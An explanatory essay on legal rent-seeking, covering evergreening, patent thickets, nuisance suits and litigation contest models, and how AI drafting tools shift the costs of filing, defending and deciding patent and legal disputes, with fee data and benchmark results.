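# Cheap AI Labor and Rent-Seeking Through Patents, Lawsuits and Regulatory Filings

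## What is rent-seeking through the law, and where does AI come in?

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States, it expires twenty years after the application. Suppose a drug company spends a decade finding a molecule that treats arthritis better than anything on sale, and patents it. For some years the company can charge far more than the pills cost to make, but patients get a better drug than they had before. Now suppose a second company sells an old drug whose main patent is about to expire. It files its twentieth patent on that drug, for a slightly different tablet coating, so that a rival with a cheap copy will have to fight the patent, design around it or wait. The coating makes no difference to patients, who keep paying the old price.

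Both companies used the same office and statute. Economists call what the second company did rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture wealth through legal or political privilege instead of creating it. "Rent" here is income above what a competitive market would pay. Most of the work is skilled writing, such as patent applications, court complaints and petitions to regulators, and AI systems now do much of that writing at a fraction of the old price. How much this matters depends on whether the price of the writing was what kept people from rent-seeking.

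### Rents and rivals

The idea of rent-seeking came out of a puzzle about monopoly. In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopolies do, counting only the sales lost because the price was too high. They left out the extra money buyers paid on the remaining sales because they treated it as a transfer from one person to another. By this measure monopoly hardly mattered, with two estimates for the United States putting the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product.

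Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) argued that this accounting left out what firms spend to become monopolies. His later *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) gives the example of a firm that spends $99 to force out its competitors and earns $100 in monopoly profit as a result. Its books show a profit of only $1, so the monopoly looks harmless, even though $99 worth of effort went solely into removing competitors. Tullock compared this with theft, in which the thief invests in burglary and the householder invests in locks, and neither investment produces anything. Defensive spending like the householder's is easy to overlook, but in legal disputes it is often the larger of the two.

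The name came from Anne Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, who studied import licences in India and Turkey. A licence let its holder buy at the world price and sell at a much higher domestic one, so firms competed for licences. Where officials shared them out in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building capacity it had no use for. In Krueger's model, people leave farming to chase licences until average earnings in the import trade, counting both those who hold a licence and those still hunting for one, fall to the farm wage. It follows that

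total rents = farm wage × number of unsuccessful hunters,

so the prize equals, roughly, the value of what the hunters would have grown had they stayed on the farm. She put the rents at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964 and those from Turkish import licences at about 15 percent of GNP in 1968.

Those figures measure the value of the rents, which equals the waste only if competition for them was as open as the model assumes. David Henderson noted in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking that Krueger did not try to estimate what share of the rents people used up in pursuing them. He added that Tullock himself, writing in 1993, tentatively thought such spending in democracies was not very large.

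Patents also fit the theory less neatly than import licences do, because the legislature creates the rent on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing* (2024) gives the usual justification, that drug makers could not recover the cost of research and clinical trials without a period of high prices. A high price behind a patent is therefore not evidence of rent-seeking in the bad sense, which depends on whether the public got an invention in exchange.

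Some rent-seekers want a payment, while others want to remove or weaken a competitor. The second aim is called market foreclosure, which means keeping rivals out of a market or raising their costs until they cannot compete. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. The large firm loses money faster than its victim and has to hope for profits later. Raising a rival's costs avoids that sacrifice because the rival cuts its output and the dominant firm can raise its price straight away, even if the rival never leaves the market. In the paper's model, the strategy is profitable when the price rise it makes possible is larger than the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. The paper's example of a cheap method is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude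 rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. A legal filing can work the same way if it is cheap to write and expensive to answer.

### How one invention becomes many patents

A patent has a description, which explains the invention, and claims, which are numbered sentences at the end that define what nobody else may do. A product infringes only if it has every element of at least one claim, so lawyers fight over single words. Infringement does not require intent. *Patents' New Salience* (Freilich 2023) points out that people can infringe a patent they have never heard of, and that most of the article's readers had probably done so that day.

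To get a patent, an applicant has to persuade an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) that the invention is new and not obvious in light of the prior art, meaning earlier public knowledge. According to the office's slides on the *Patent examination process*, the examiner sends a first action, often a rejection, and the applicant argues back or narrows the claims. The examiner then replies with a "final" action, but the applicant can still appeal or ask for continued examination. Examiners have relatively little time for each application and, according to Freilich, make many mistakes, so many invalid patents get through. The standard defense is that most patents are never enforced or licensed, so scrutinizing all of them carefully would waste money.

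While a patent application is pending, its owner can file a continuation, which is a later application that uses the same description to claim more, or different, things. The law treats the new claims as if they had the original filing date, so a rival's product that came out in the meantime does not count as prior art against them. The owner may even draft the claims with that product in mind, as long as the original description supports them. The twenty-year patent term runs from the earliest application that the continuation refers back to, so a continuation adds patents without extending the term.

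To get extra years of protection, a patent holder must file a new application on another feature, such as the coating in the example above. Critics call this practice evergreening, and they call a buildup of overlapping patents on one product a patent thicket. The two often occur together, but evergreening delays the date when the last patent expires, while a thicket makes it more expensive for competitors to enter the market before that date.

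The USPTO will normally refuse to give an owner a second patent on an obvious variant of its own invention. The owner can overcome the refusal by filing a terminal disclaimer, which promises that the second patent will expire no later than the first and that nobody will enforce it unless both stay under common ownership (or, in some joint research projects, common enforcement). The disclaimer keeps the owner from stretching the term but doesn't limit the number of such patents. A competitor who defeats the first patent still has to defeat the second, because US courts have held that a terminal disclaimer is not an admission that the variant is obvious. In *Terminal Disclaimer Practice To Obviate Nonstatutory Double Patenting* (2024), the USPTO described the cost of challenging each such patent separately as "prohibitive" and proposed that a patent tied to another by a terminal disclaimer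 should become unenforceable once a claim of the other had been struck down over prior art. It withdrew the proposal in December 2024.

### How a lawsuit runs

Patent owners have to enforce their patents themselves, usually by suing in a federal district court. Most stages of a patent suit are the same as in other American civil suits.

The suit begins with a complaint, which sets out who did what and which right it violated. The defendant ordinarily has three weeks from receiving it to respond, and may ask the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding whether to dismiss, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a plausible violation, so a well-drafted complaint can survive even if no evidence supports it. The case then moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery is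 often the most expensive stage, and it can cost one side more than the other, because a company that makes and sells a product has far more engineers, emails and sales records to produce than one that only owns patents. In patent cases the judge must also decide what the disputed words in the claims mean. Either side can then ask for judgment without a trial by arguing that no important fact is in dispute. If the judge refuses, the case goes to trial.

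Few suits get that far, because the parties can settle at any time and most do. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose, so even a defendant who is certain of winning has to compare the settlement offer with the legal fees for fighting the case. Patent owners also have an advantage in court, where a granted patent is presumed valid. The defendant has to prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil claims.

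### Three costs, and the one that AI reaches first

Every filing of this sort creates three costs. The filing cost falls on the party who files, and includes the cost of finding a target. The response cost falls on the party who has to answer, and includes lawyers' fees and sales lost to delay. The adjudication cost falls on the court or agency that has to decide.

| Filing | Filing cost | Response cost | Adjudication cost |
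|---|---|---|---|
| Patent application | Drafting the description and claims; office fees | Rivals' search, legal analysis and redesign | Examiner's time |
| Infringement suit | Finding a target; comparing claims with its product; drafting the complaint | Defense lawyers, discovery, distracted staff, postponed sales | Judge's and jury's time |
| Petition asking a regulator to hold up a rival's product | Drafting the arguments and assembling the evidence | The rival's reply and any delay in approval | Agency staff's time |

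AI lowers the filing cost first, because filing is mostly reading and writing, and the filer can adopt a new tool without anybody's permission. A language model can also draft a reply brief, but much of the response cost comes from things AI can't remove, such as an engineer's time giving sworn testimony or a year of lost sales. Adjudication is even slower to change, because a judge or an official has to answer for the decision. If only the filing cost falls, filers gain an advantage, though a matching fall in the response cost could undo it. Formal models of the decision to sue make that comparison exact.

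Freilich anticipated part of this before the current generation of AI models. She argues that most patents are neglected, and that the system tolerates millions of doubtful ones because finding an infringer and suing costs too much to be worthwhile. Software that searches patents and products cheaply removes that protection. One of her examples is an Amazon program that decided a patent owner's infringement complaint against a seller's product for $4,000, far less than litigation costs. The program did not consider whether the patent was valid, an issue that comes up in almost every patent suit in court. Skipping that difficult question was partly how Amazon kept the cost down, but a weak patent is worth more where its validity can't be challenged.

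### Telling abuse from ordinary use

None of these procedures requires an owner to explain why it is filing. A patent examiner checks whether a coating is new and not obvious, not why the company wants to patent it. Drug manufacturers say that their later patents protect real improvements, as Congress intended, and that words like "evergreening" and "thicket" are, in the Congressional Research Service's paraphrase, "unfairly pejorative". At least some later patents do protect real improvements, such as a new formulation that spares patients a daily injection. When the USPTO asked for comments on terminal disclaimers, some commenters replied that applicants often file them just to save time and money, without conceding anything about the merits. AbbVie's patents on the arthritis drug Humira, the best-known disputed portfolio, also have defenders.

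Asking the people involved would not settle the matter either. Krueger observed that most rent-seekers do not see themselves as such, and that they usually work in businesses that also make or distribute something. For example, the same legal department may file the patent on the molecule and the patent on the coating in the same week.

In antitrust economics, Salop and Scheffman proposed judging conduct by whether it profits the dominant firm, injures its rivals and harms consumers. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) asks whether the conduct puts rivals at enough of a cost disadvantage to let the firm raise its price. Without adjustment, these tests would flag too many patents. The patent on the better arthritis drug is profitable, hurts companies that would like to copy the drug, and keeps the price up.

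A narrower test is whether the filing would still be profitable if it could not impose the cost or delay of a dispute on others. The delay that a valid patent causes copyists doesn't count, because patents are supposed to cause it. If a court decided every question of validity and infringement correctly, instantly and for free, the first company would still patent its molecule. The second would not patent its coating if the coating were obvious, since the patent would be struck down as soon as a rival challenged it. Suits brought only because the defendant will pay $200,000 to avoid a $2 million defense would also disappear. Applying the test doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, and outsiders can sometimes observe relevant evidence, such as whether settlements track the cost of defense or the value of the invention, and whether an owner drops its case when the other side decides to fight.

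The test makes mistakes in both directions. Because real examiners and courts err, an honest inventor may file several overlapping patents as insurance against losing one to a bad decision. That insurance would be worthless in the imaginary court, so the test flags a filing that most people would call prudent. The test also passes any patent that is valid under current law, however small the improvement and however high the price it supports. If the coating is new and not obvious, the second company's patent passes, and the complaint is about the standard Congress and the courts have set for patents.

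## How does a cheaper filing change the decision to file or sue?

In economists' litigation models of the early 1980s, a plaintiff could win only by going to trial, so a defendant who knew the plaintiff would never go that far had no reason to pay. Real defendants often paid anyway. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explained this by adding the rule that a defendant who ignores a complaint loses by default.

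In one example, filing a claim costs the plaintiff $25, and taking it through trial would cost another $100. The claim is for $1,000 but has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding, so a trial is worth $10 on average and the plaintiff would never pay $100 for one. Both sides know this. The plaintiff files anyway and demands $180. The defendant can pay, ignore the suit and lose $1,000, or spend $200 on a defense, after which the plaintiff will drop the case. Paying is the cheapest option, as it would be for any demand below $200. This is a nuisance suit, one whose settlement value comes mainly from what it would cost the defendant to fight.

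For the general rule, let f be the cost of filing, b the cost of defense, a the plaintiff's cost of going through trial, p the chance of winning and w the amount at stake. If pw is less than a, the plaintiff would not go to trial, and files whenever

f < min(b, w),

collecting min(b, w) in settlement. If pw is at least a, the plaintiff would go to trial, and the settlement rises to min(b + pw, w).

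The chance of winning does not appear in the condition for filing an empty threat, so the strength of the claim doesn't affect whether the bluff is profitable. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue without lawyers, suggests that as AI makes complaints cheaper, merit may similarly matter less in the decision to file. The same mechanism also helps people with good claims. In another of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost $250. A trial isn't worth it, yet the plaintiff can still settle for up to $200.

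*AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) applies this model to generative AI and finds that frivolous suits become more common if the filing cost falls faster than the defense cost, and less common if the defense cost falls faster. If both costs in the example fall by 80 percent, to $5 for filing and $40 for defense, the profit from a nuisance suit drops from $175 to $35. The incentive has therefore shrunk by Thompson's measure, which is the gap between the two costs. But if there are enough targets, the plaintiff can make up the difference by suing five people, which costs the same $25 as one suit did before and brings in the same $200 in settlements.

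Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, pointed out that a person deciding whether to sue counts only their own legal expenses, while society also bears the defendant's. If only the cost of filing falls, the plaintiff's expenses become an even smaller share of the total. Plaintiffs also ignore a suit's benefits to others, such as deterring future wrongdoers, so cheaper lawsuits are not always harmful.

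### When is the threat real?

The nuisance result holds only if the defendant must spend the full $200 before the plaintiff has to do anything more. If a $10 denial were enough to avoid losing by default, the defendant could file one and wait, and the plaintiff would give up. In an American court, the cheap response is a motion to dismiss, but a well-drafted complaint can survive one, and AI makes good drafting cheaper.

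If a defendant can cheaply test whether a plaintiff is bluffing, a weak claim is worth something only if the plaintiff would really continue after the defendant refused to pay. Consider a 5 percent chance of winning $1 million, which is worth $50,000. If pursuing the case costs $100,000, the plaintiff would drop it. If AI cuts that cost to $20,000, the plaintiff would go ahead and expect to clear $30,000. The defendant then faces an expected loss of $50,000 plus, say, $400,000 in defense costs, and should be willing to pay up to $450,000 to settle a claim it could previously have ignored. The change is much smaller if the defendant could never test the threat cheaply, because in Rosenberg and Shavell's model even a plaintiff who was bluffing would have collected $400,000.

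If the defendant uses the same AI tools and its defense cost falls from $400,000 to $100,000, the most it will pay to settle falls from $450,000 to $150,000. More claims become viable than before, but each is worth less.

Those figures are upper limits on the settlement. The plaintiff in this example would accept anything above $30,000, and the actual amount depends on bargaining. Splitting the range evenly would give $240,000 before the fall in defense cost and $90,000 after it.

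A narrower range also makes settlement more likely to fail, which is why Thompson expects cheaper litigation to send more cases to trial. Suppose the plaintiff now puts its chance of winning at 20 percent while the defendant still puts it at 5 percent. At the old costs of $100,000 and $400,000, the plaintiff wants at least $100,000 and the defendant will pay up to $450,000, so they can settle. At the new costs of $20,000 and $100,000, the plaintiff wants at least $180,000 and the defendant will pay at most $150,000, so they can't. AI could also help close this kind of gap. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, models software that predicts trial results, and finds that parties who disagree about their chances would buy the prediction and resolve the disagreement. This wouldn't help with Rosenberg and Shavell's nuisance suit, where both sides already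 agree that the claim is weak.

AI may add less here than the arithmetic suggests, because some "empty" threats were already credible. In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996), Bebchuk observed that litigants pay their costs over time instead of all at once. Suppose that in the $100,000 case, the plaintiff pays $60,000 in the first half and $40,000 in the second, while the defendant pays $200,000 in each. At the halfway point, the plaintiff would continue, because spending another $40,000 buys a claim worth $50,000. The defendant would then pay up to $250,000 to end the case, and the plaintiff would accept anything above $10,000. If they split the difference, they settle for $130,000, so the first $60,000 is worth spending. The threat is therefore credible from the start, even though the plaintiff would lose money if the suit ran to the end. In *On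 Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk showed that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

Prepaying for legal work can have the same effect. In a survey of nuisance-suit models, Rasmusen gives the example of a plaintiff with salaried in-house lawyers. One more suit costs that plaintiff little as long as the lawyers have nothing else to do. An AI subscription comes close to this, and the software can draft a complaint without delaying other work.

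### A contest over a fixed prize

So far, each defense has had a fixed cost. But in a fight over a profitable drug, the amount of work isn't fixed. Either side can always commission another expert report, and has more reason to if the other side just did. Economists usually model this with the contest that Tullock introduced. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, lists litigation among its applications.

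Two sides compete for a prize worth V. Side 1 produces an amount of argument x₁ at a cost of c₁ per unit, and side 2 produces x₂ at c₂ per unit. Each side's chance of winning is its share of all the argument produced, so side 1's expected profit is

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁.

Side 1 keeps adding argument until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. Side 2 does the same, which gives two conditions:

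V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂.

Dividing the first by the second gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, so both sides spend the same amount of money, even if one of them gets far more argument for it. Side 1 therefore wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂), and each side spends

V·c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

Under the formula, with a prize of $100 million and equal costs, each side spends $25 million and has an even chance of winning. If AI cuts both sides' costs by 80 percent, each side still spends $25 million and has the same chance, but produces five times as much argument. Neither side keeps the savings, because each gains more by spending them on extra argument.

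That extra argument means more work for whoever has to read it. Suppose a finished page used to cost $1,000 and now costs $200, so the two sides together produce 250,000 pages instead of 50,000. At fifty pages an hour, a judge who read everything would need 5,000 hours instead of 1,000, or about two and a half working years instead of half of one. No judge would do this, so realistically judges would skim the pages, delegate the reading or delay the case.

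Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, make the same argument about litigation without the algebra, and cite the digitization of documents as a precedent. Search software made each document cheaper to review, but litigants also had many more documents to request and to hide things in. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. This is weak evidence for the model, since the amount of electronic data was growing for other reasons, and Curl and his co-authors say that causal claims are difficult here. It does at least show that total costs can rise while review gets cheaper.

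If only the attacker's cost falls by 80 percent, the attacker wins 83 percent of the time and each side spends about $13.9 million. The defender spends less because more argument would do it little good. After legal costs, its expected profit falls from $25 million to $2.8 million, while the attacker's rises from $25 million to $69.4 million. Total legal spending falls by almost half, but legal spending doesn't capture all the harm. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) also counts the loss that arises when the prize goes to the party that values it less. If the prize is the power to keep a cheaper drug off the market, patients bear a further loss that appears in neither side's accounts.

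A page limit changes these results a good deal. If a court limits each side to the amount of argument it made before costs fell, an 80 percent drop in both sides' costs cuts each side's spending from $25 million to $5 million. If only the attacker's costs fall, the attacker saves the same $20 million, but its chance of winning stays at 50 percent.

| Change in drafting cost | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Attacker wins | Total argument (before = 1) |
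|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $25m | 50% | 1 |
| Both fall 80% | $25m | $25m | 50% | 5 |
| Only attacker's falls 80% | $13.9m | $13.9m | 83% | 1.7 |
| Both fall 80%, with page limit | $5m | $5m | 50% | 1 |
| Only attacker's falls 80%, with page limit | $5m | $25m | 50% | 1 |

Courts often limit the length of briefs, so the unlimited contest is too pessimistic a model for briefs. It fits better where volume is harder to limit, such as in discovery requests, continuations or the number of separate suits.

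How much of the prize goes on argument also depends on how steeply costs rise as a side produces more. So far each page has cost as much as the one before. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the more general result. If the cost of effort rises as x to the power γ, then N equal contenders together spend a share of the prize equal to

(1/γ)·(N − 1)/N.

The price of a page does not appear in the formula, so an equal percentage cut in everyone's costs leaves spending unchanged for any γ. Changing γ does change spending. With γ = 2, producing twice as much costs four times as much, and two contenders together spend a quarter of the prize, compared with half when γ = 1. Human legal work plausibly has rising costs like these, because good specialists are scarce and large teams are hard to run. AI drafting is closer to a flat price per page. If it moved γ from 2 to 1, the two sides' combined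 spending would double from $25 million to $50 million, regardless of how much the price per page fell.

The earlier claim that cheaper defense makes each suit worth less assumed that the defense bill would fall to $100,000. If both sides produce more instead, the bill may stay near $400,000, and the defendant will still pay up to $450,000. The bill could even rise. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a defense lawyer says that suits by people without lawyers, most of whom she suspects of using AI, can cost 10 to 15 percent more to defend than a typical employment claim.

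The price of AI may also go back up. In *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*, Hoffman expects consumers and firms to use software to argue over words like "timely" with no obvious benefit to anyone, but doubts that computing will stay nearly free. In the basic contest, an equal price rise for both sides would reduce the amount of argument without changing spending.

### What happens when anyone can enter?

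More than two parties can pursue the same rent. For example, dozens of patent owners may each want a share of what one phone earns. Under Corchón's formula, n equal contenders with a constant cost per page together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, whatever that cost is. Two contenders together spend half of the prize, five spend 80 percent and ten spend 90 percent. When ten contenders compete for $100 million, each spends $9 million for a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects to come out $1 million ahead.

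If entry is free, people keep joining until the expected profit is no better than what they could earn elsewhere. This is the condition that Krueger used for licence hunters and farm wages. Each contender's profit is V/n², so if taking part means giving up ρ, the number of contenders is

n = √(V/ρ).

Here ρ can include setup costs as well as earnings given up. If ρ is $25 million, two contenders enter, and if it is $1 million, ten do. In both cases, the contenders use up the whole $100 million prize, counting entry costs. With two contenders, $50 million goes to argument and $50 million to entry, while with ten, $90 million goes to argument and $10 million to entry.

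The effect of cheap drafting therefore depends on who could already enter the contest. If a need for rare expertise kept out all but two contenders, and those two were making a profit, opening the contest raises the waste from half the prize toward all of it. If anyone could already enter, the waste already equaled the whole prize, and cheaper entry mostly shifts money from the cost of entering to arguments that somebody has to read.

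New entrants can also drive others out. If two contenders have costs 80 percent below those of a third, the third does best by spending nothing. A small company without good AI tools might then stop defending its position, and outsiders could mistake this for an absence of conflict.

### Prizes, reputations and judges

In the basic contest, the prize is fixed. Corchón also considers prizes that grow with the total effort, which leads each contender to put in more. Patents can work this way, since an owner who writes more claims may cover more of its rivals' products.

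The contest also happens all at once, while real cases run through motions, hearings and appeals. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that in a contest of several battles, the contenders together always spend less than the prize is worth, partly because a side that falls behind gets discouraged. This limits the waste, but a patent owner may want to discourage a rival. A rival facing a patent thicket may have to win on every patent, while the owner has to win on only one, so the rival is presumably the one who gives up.

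Defendants who expect to be sued repeatedly have options that a single-case model leaves out. They can fight one suit at a loss to build a reputation for toughness, and they can reuse work from one suit in the next. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a defendant facing 1,000 related nuisance suits, with $20,000 of shared preparation and $50 of work specific to each suit. The defense then costs $70 per suit, and anyone whose filing cost is higher than that won't sue. AI weakens this protection if it brings the filing cost below $70, although it may also reduce the $50. The protection doesn't work against a filer who sues 1,000 different shops once each, unless the shops pool their defense.

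Perhaps the largest omission from both the nuisance-suit model and the contest is the judge's ability to change the rules. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that courts and legislatures have historically responded to surges in litigation by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats". They might, for instance, require more detail in a complaint or stronger evidence. They have a strong reason to do so because, as *Pro Se Automation* points out, a magazine that gets too many submissions can hire more editors, but a court can't easily expand its capacity to decide cases.

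In the nuisance model, a stricter standard lowers the plaintiff's chance of winning, p, and raises the plaintiff's costs, which could cancel much of the effect of cheaper drafting. But it does this to every plaintiff, including the one with a 70 percent chance of winning $300. Arbel worries that people who can finally afford to sue will find that their rights have narrowed.

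## How much does AI cut the cost of attack and of defense?

The best public source of prices for American patent work is the American Intellectual Property Law Association's survey of lawyers, conducted every two years. Its *Report of the Economic Survey 2025* (2025) gives the prices lawyers charged in 2024, before AI agents could do much legal work on their own, so it is a fair baseline. A couple of hundred respondents gave figures for routine patent work. Only a few dozen did so for lawsuits (34 for patent suits in general, 22 for defending against suits brought by companies that make no products), so even a large change in those figures between editions may not reflect a real change in prices.

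*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of what AI can do in patent work. It gave seven AI models 510 tasks drawn from real patents, court rulings and patent office decisions. The models acted as agents, searching a patent database and working through many steps. Hu and colleagues work for PatSnap, which sells patent software and may benefit from low scores for general-purpose agents. The best models they tested are no longer their makers' strongest, so today's best models would probably score higher.

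### Getting a patent

According to AIPLA, lawyers' median fee for writing a patent application in 2024 was $8,000 for a simple one and $10,000 to $12,000 for a complex one. A simple application cost $7,000 in 2008. The average hourly rate rose from $300 to $525 over the same period, so the fee for a simple application covered about 23 hours of work in 2008 and about 15 in 2024. Lawyers seem to have started spending less time on each application long before they had language models to help.

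Drafting is also among the tasks that agents do best. Hu and colleagues gave each agent a description of an invention and asked for a complete application, which another AI model graded against criteria reviewed by patent experts. The best agent produced a usable draft in 77 percent of 60 cases. The drafts were weakest in their dependent claims, which add detail to a broader claim and can survive if a court strikes the broader one down. In one setup, all seven models got full marks for the form of the description but only 41 to 53 out of 100 for the layering of these claims. This weakness matters more to an inventor who expects to defend the patent in court than to a company that wants many patents for rivals to work through.

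Some companies are now doing this work themselves. IPWatchdog's *Patent Law Firms Face the AI Squeeze as Clients Internalize More Work*, an opinion piece from May 2026, describes clients who want to draft in-house and pay outside lawyers only for targeted help. It also describes an "illusion of efficiency", in which clients send long AI-written descriptions of an invention and the lawyer spends hours working out what the inventor actually invented. US law requires a human inventor, so variations that came only from the software can make the patent worthless. The piece gives no figures for either trend. In AIPLA's survey, few firms reported handing tasks to outsiders or to AI in 2024.

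Official patent fees have gone up. The USPTO's *Current fee schedule* lists $2,000 for filing, search and examination, $1,290 when the patent issues, and $14,470 in maintenance fees over its life, with discounts for small applicants. Filing, search and examination cost $1,820 until January 2025, according to the law firm Troutman. Some fees also rise with the number of claims, which discourages long applications without forbidding them. Each claim after the twentieth costs $200, and each independent claim (one that doesn't build on another) after the third costs $600. If an AI tool drafted 100 claims, ten of them independent, the applicant would owe an extra $20,200.

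After filing, the applicant has to answer the examiner's objections, at $2,250 to $3,500 per reply. The best AI agent wrote a usable reply in nine of 40 cases, and most wrote none. In one setup, a leading model's replies scored 86 out of 100 for completeness and compliance but 32 for understanding the case and choosing a strategy. A bad reply can do lasting damage, because an owner who narrows a claim to satisfy the examiner usually can't recover the coverage given up in court. An applicant who runs out of replies can pay to continue. Fish & Richardson's *New USPTO Patent Fees Go Into Effect January 19, 2025* lists a 43 percent rise, to $2,860, in the fee for the second and each later request to continue.

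A simple patent with two replies to the patent office costs about $16,500 in total to obtain. If AI writes the draft and a lawyer spends five hours checking it, drafting costs about $2,600 instead of $8,000. That reduces the cost of obtaining the patent by a third, or by a sixth when the cost of keeping it in force for its full term is included.

AI saves even less on continuations, because they reuse an existing description. A continuation filed more than nine years after the original carries a $4,000 surcharge, which raises total official fees through issue to $7,290. A terminal disclaimer adds only $183. AI can help write the new claims, but it can't reduce any of these fees.

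### Suing on a patent

A patent owner who wants to sue first has to decide which patents to use and against whom. The main working document for this is a claim chart, a table that matches each element of a patent claim to a feature of the accused product. AIPLA's survey doesn't include a price for claim charts. The closest item is a lawyer's opinion on whether someone infringes a given patent, which cost $10,000 in every edition from 2008 to 2022 and $7,500 in 2024. AI may have contributed to the drop, but AIPLA doesn't explain it, and the price of opinions on validity hardly changed.

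At $7,500 per legal opinion, no patent owner checks every patent against every product. Comparing 50 patents with 200 products would take 10,000 opinions and cost $75 million. If software instead did a rough first pass for $2 per comparison, and lawyers examined only the ten most promising matches at $7,500 each, the search would cost $95,000. Even if the software missed half of the real matches, the owner would still have plenty to choose from.

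Fish & Richardson's *The AI Arms Race in Patent Litigation* predicts this kind of screening. The firm, which litigates patents, expects software to rank possible targets across hundreds of patents before a lawyer spends an hour on any of them. It gives no measurements.

Agents are still unreliable at matching the elements of a patent claim to evidence. The best agent in PatentAgentBench scored 55 out of 100 on claim charts, measured by F1, which penalizes both missed and false matches. Most models were better at identifying a claim's elements than at finding evidence for each one. The test also used documents, whereas a real infringement chart has to describe a product whose inner workings may be secret.

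Someone therefore has to check the chart before it goes to court. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, even if another person or an AI wrote it. In *This Article Was Written Entirely by AI*, Cooley and Harding (2026) describe a patent case, Lexos Media v. Overstock, in which the judge sanctioned all five lawyers who had signed filings with defective AI-generated material, not just the one who had used the tool. The fines totaled $12,000, which is small compared with the cost of a patent suit.

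Their article is a small test of how much checking AI-written text still needs. ChatGPT wrote all of it from one prompt, and the two lawyers reviewed the citations but did not change the text. In the version on their firm's website, several endnotes cite note 2 for an ethics opinion that is in note 1. The error is trivial, and a typesetter may have caused it, but finding such errors takes a careful reader.

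Most of the cost of defending a patent suit comes after the opening stage. When a company that makes no products sues with $1 million to $10 million at risk, AIPLA's median cost of defense is $50,000 through the opening stage, $450,000 by the end of discovery, motions and claim construction, and $1.35 million through trial and appeal. AI can sort documents, draft requests and prepare questions for witnesses, but it can't testify in place of the engineer who designed the product. It can also draft an expert's report, but a qualified person has to adopt the report's opinions and defend them under cross-examination. The judge still decides how long a trial can last. Trial and appeal account for two-thirds of the full cost, though most defendants settle before trial.

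Fish & Richardson also expects the minimum stake that justifies a suit to fall, so that owners will pursue smaller companies and smaller sums. Suppose an owner has a 30 percent chance of winning and would spend $750,000 to take the case through appeal, which is AIPLA's median for patent suits of this size. The case is worth bringing if at least $2.5 million is at stake. If AI saves 30 percent of the pretrial cost and 10 percent of the rest, the total falls to $585,000 and the minimum stake to $1.95 million, a drop of about a fifth. That helps the owner modestly. AI changes screening much more, because it makes affordable a search that almost nobody would have paid for before.

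### What have studies measured?

The 30 percent in that example comes from an experiment on reading legal complaints, which *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes along with other trials. In the experiment, 206 law students worked with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. In another trial, 59 law students did drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, and the quality of their work changed little. In a third, four software lawyers saved a lot of time checking dataset licences with AI help, but the researchers didn't quantify the effect on accuracy.

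The paper's own randomized trial used debt cases in which the defendant never responded and the court had to decide whether to rule for the creditor. Reviewers with AI help were faster and more accurate than those without it, which suggests that AI could reduce adjudication costs, at least in routine cases.

None of these trials involved a patent dispute. The trials that used older models may understate what AI can save now. But a law firm might save less than the students did, because its lawyers, unlike a student with a single assignment, have to consult clients and satisfy supervising partners.

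Benchmark scores have improved quickly, but by how much depends on the grading. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the best score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64 percent in early 2023 to 89 percent in October 2026. Tests that demand a fully correct answer are harder. On one such test of legal research, the best pass rate rose from 48 percent in July 2026 to 55 percent in October. On another, no model has met every requirement in any matter. Partly correct work is good enough for an owner screening 10,000 possible matches, but a court can fine someone for a filing with one invented precedent, however good the rest is.

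### The defender's tools

A company accused of infringement can use AI to search for prior art that would invalidate the patent. A lawyer's opinion on validity costs about $10,000. In PatentAgentBench, the best agent found 55 percent of the earlier documents that patent officials relied on in deciding real challenges, though most agents found less than a third. These scores may understate how useful the agents are, because an agent gets no credit for a good document that the original challenger missed, and one good document can be enough to defeat a claim. Fish & Richardson expects AI searches to reach old technical papers, engineering forums and the edit histories of open-source software, where human searchers rarely have time to look.

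AI can also warn a company before anyone sues, by monitoring competitors' published patent applications, so that the company can change a product while changes are still cheap. But a company that knew about a patent may face a claim of willful infringement, for which a judge can increase the damages. The warnings are also incomplete. When agents had to find every patent that might block a product, the best agents succeeded in 55 percent of cases.

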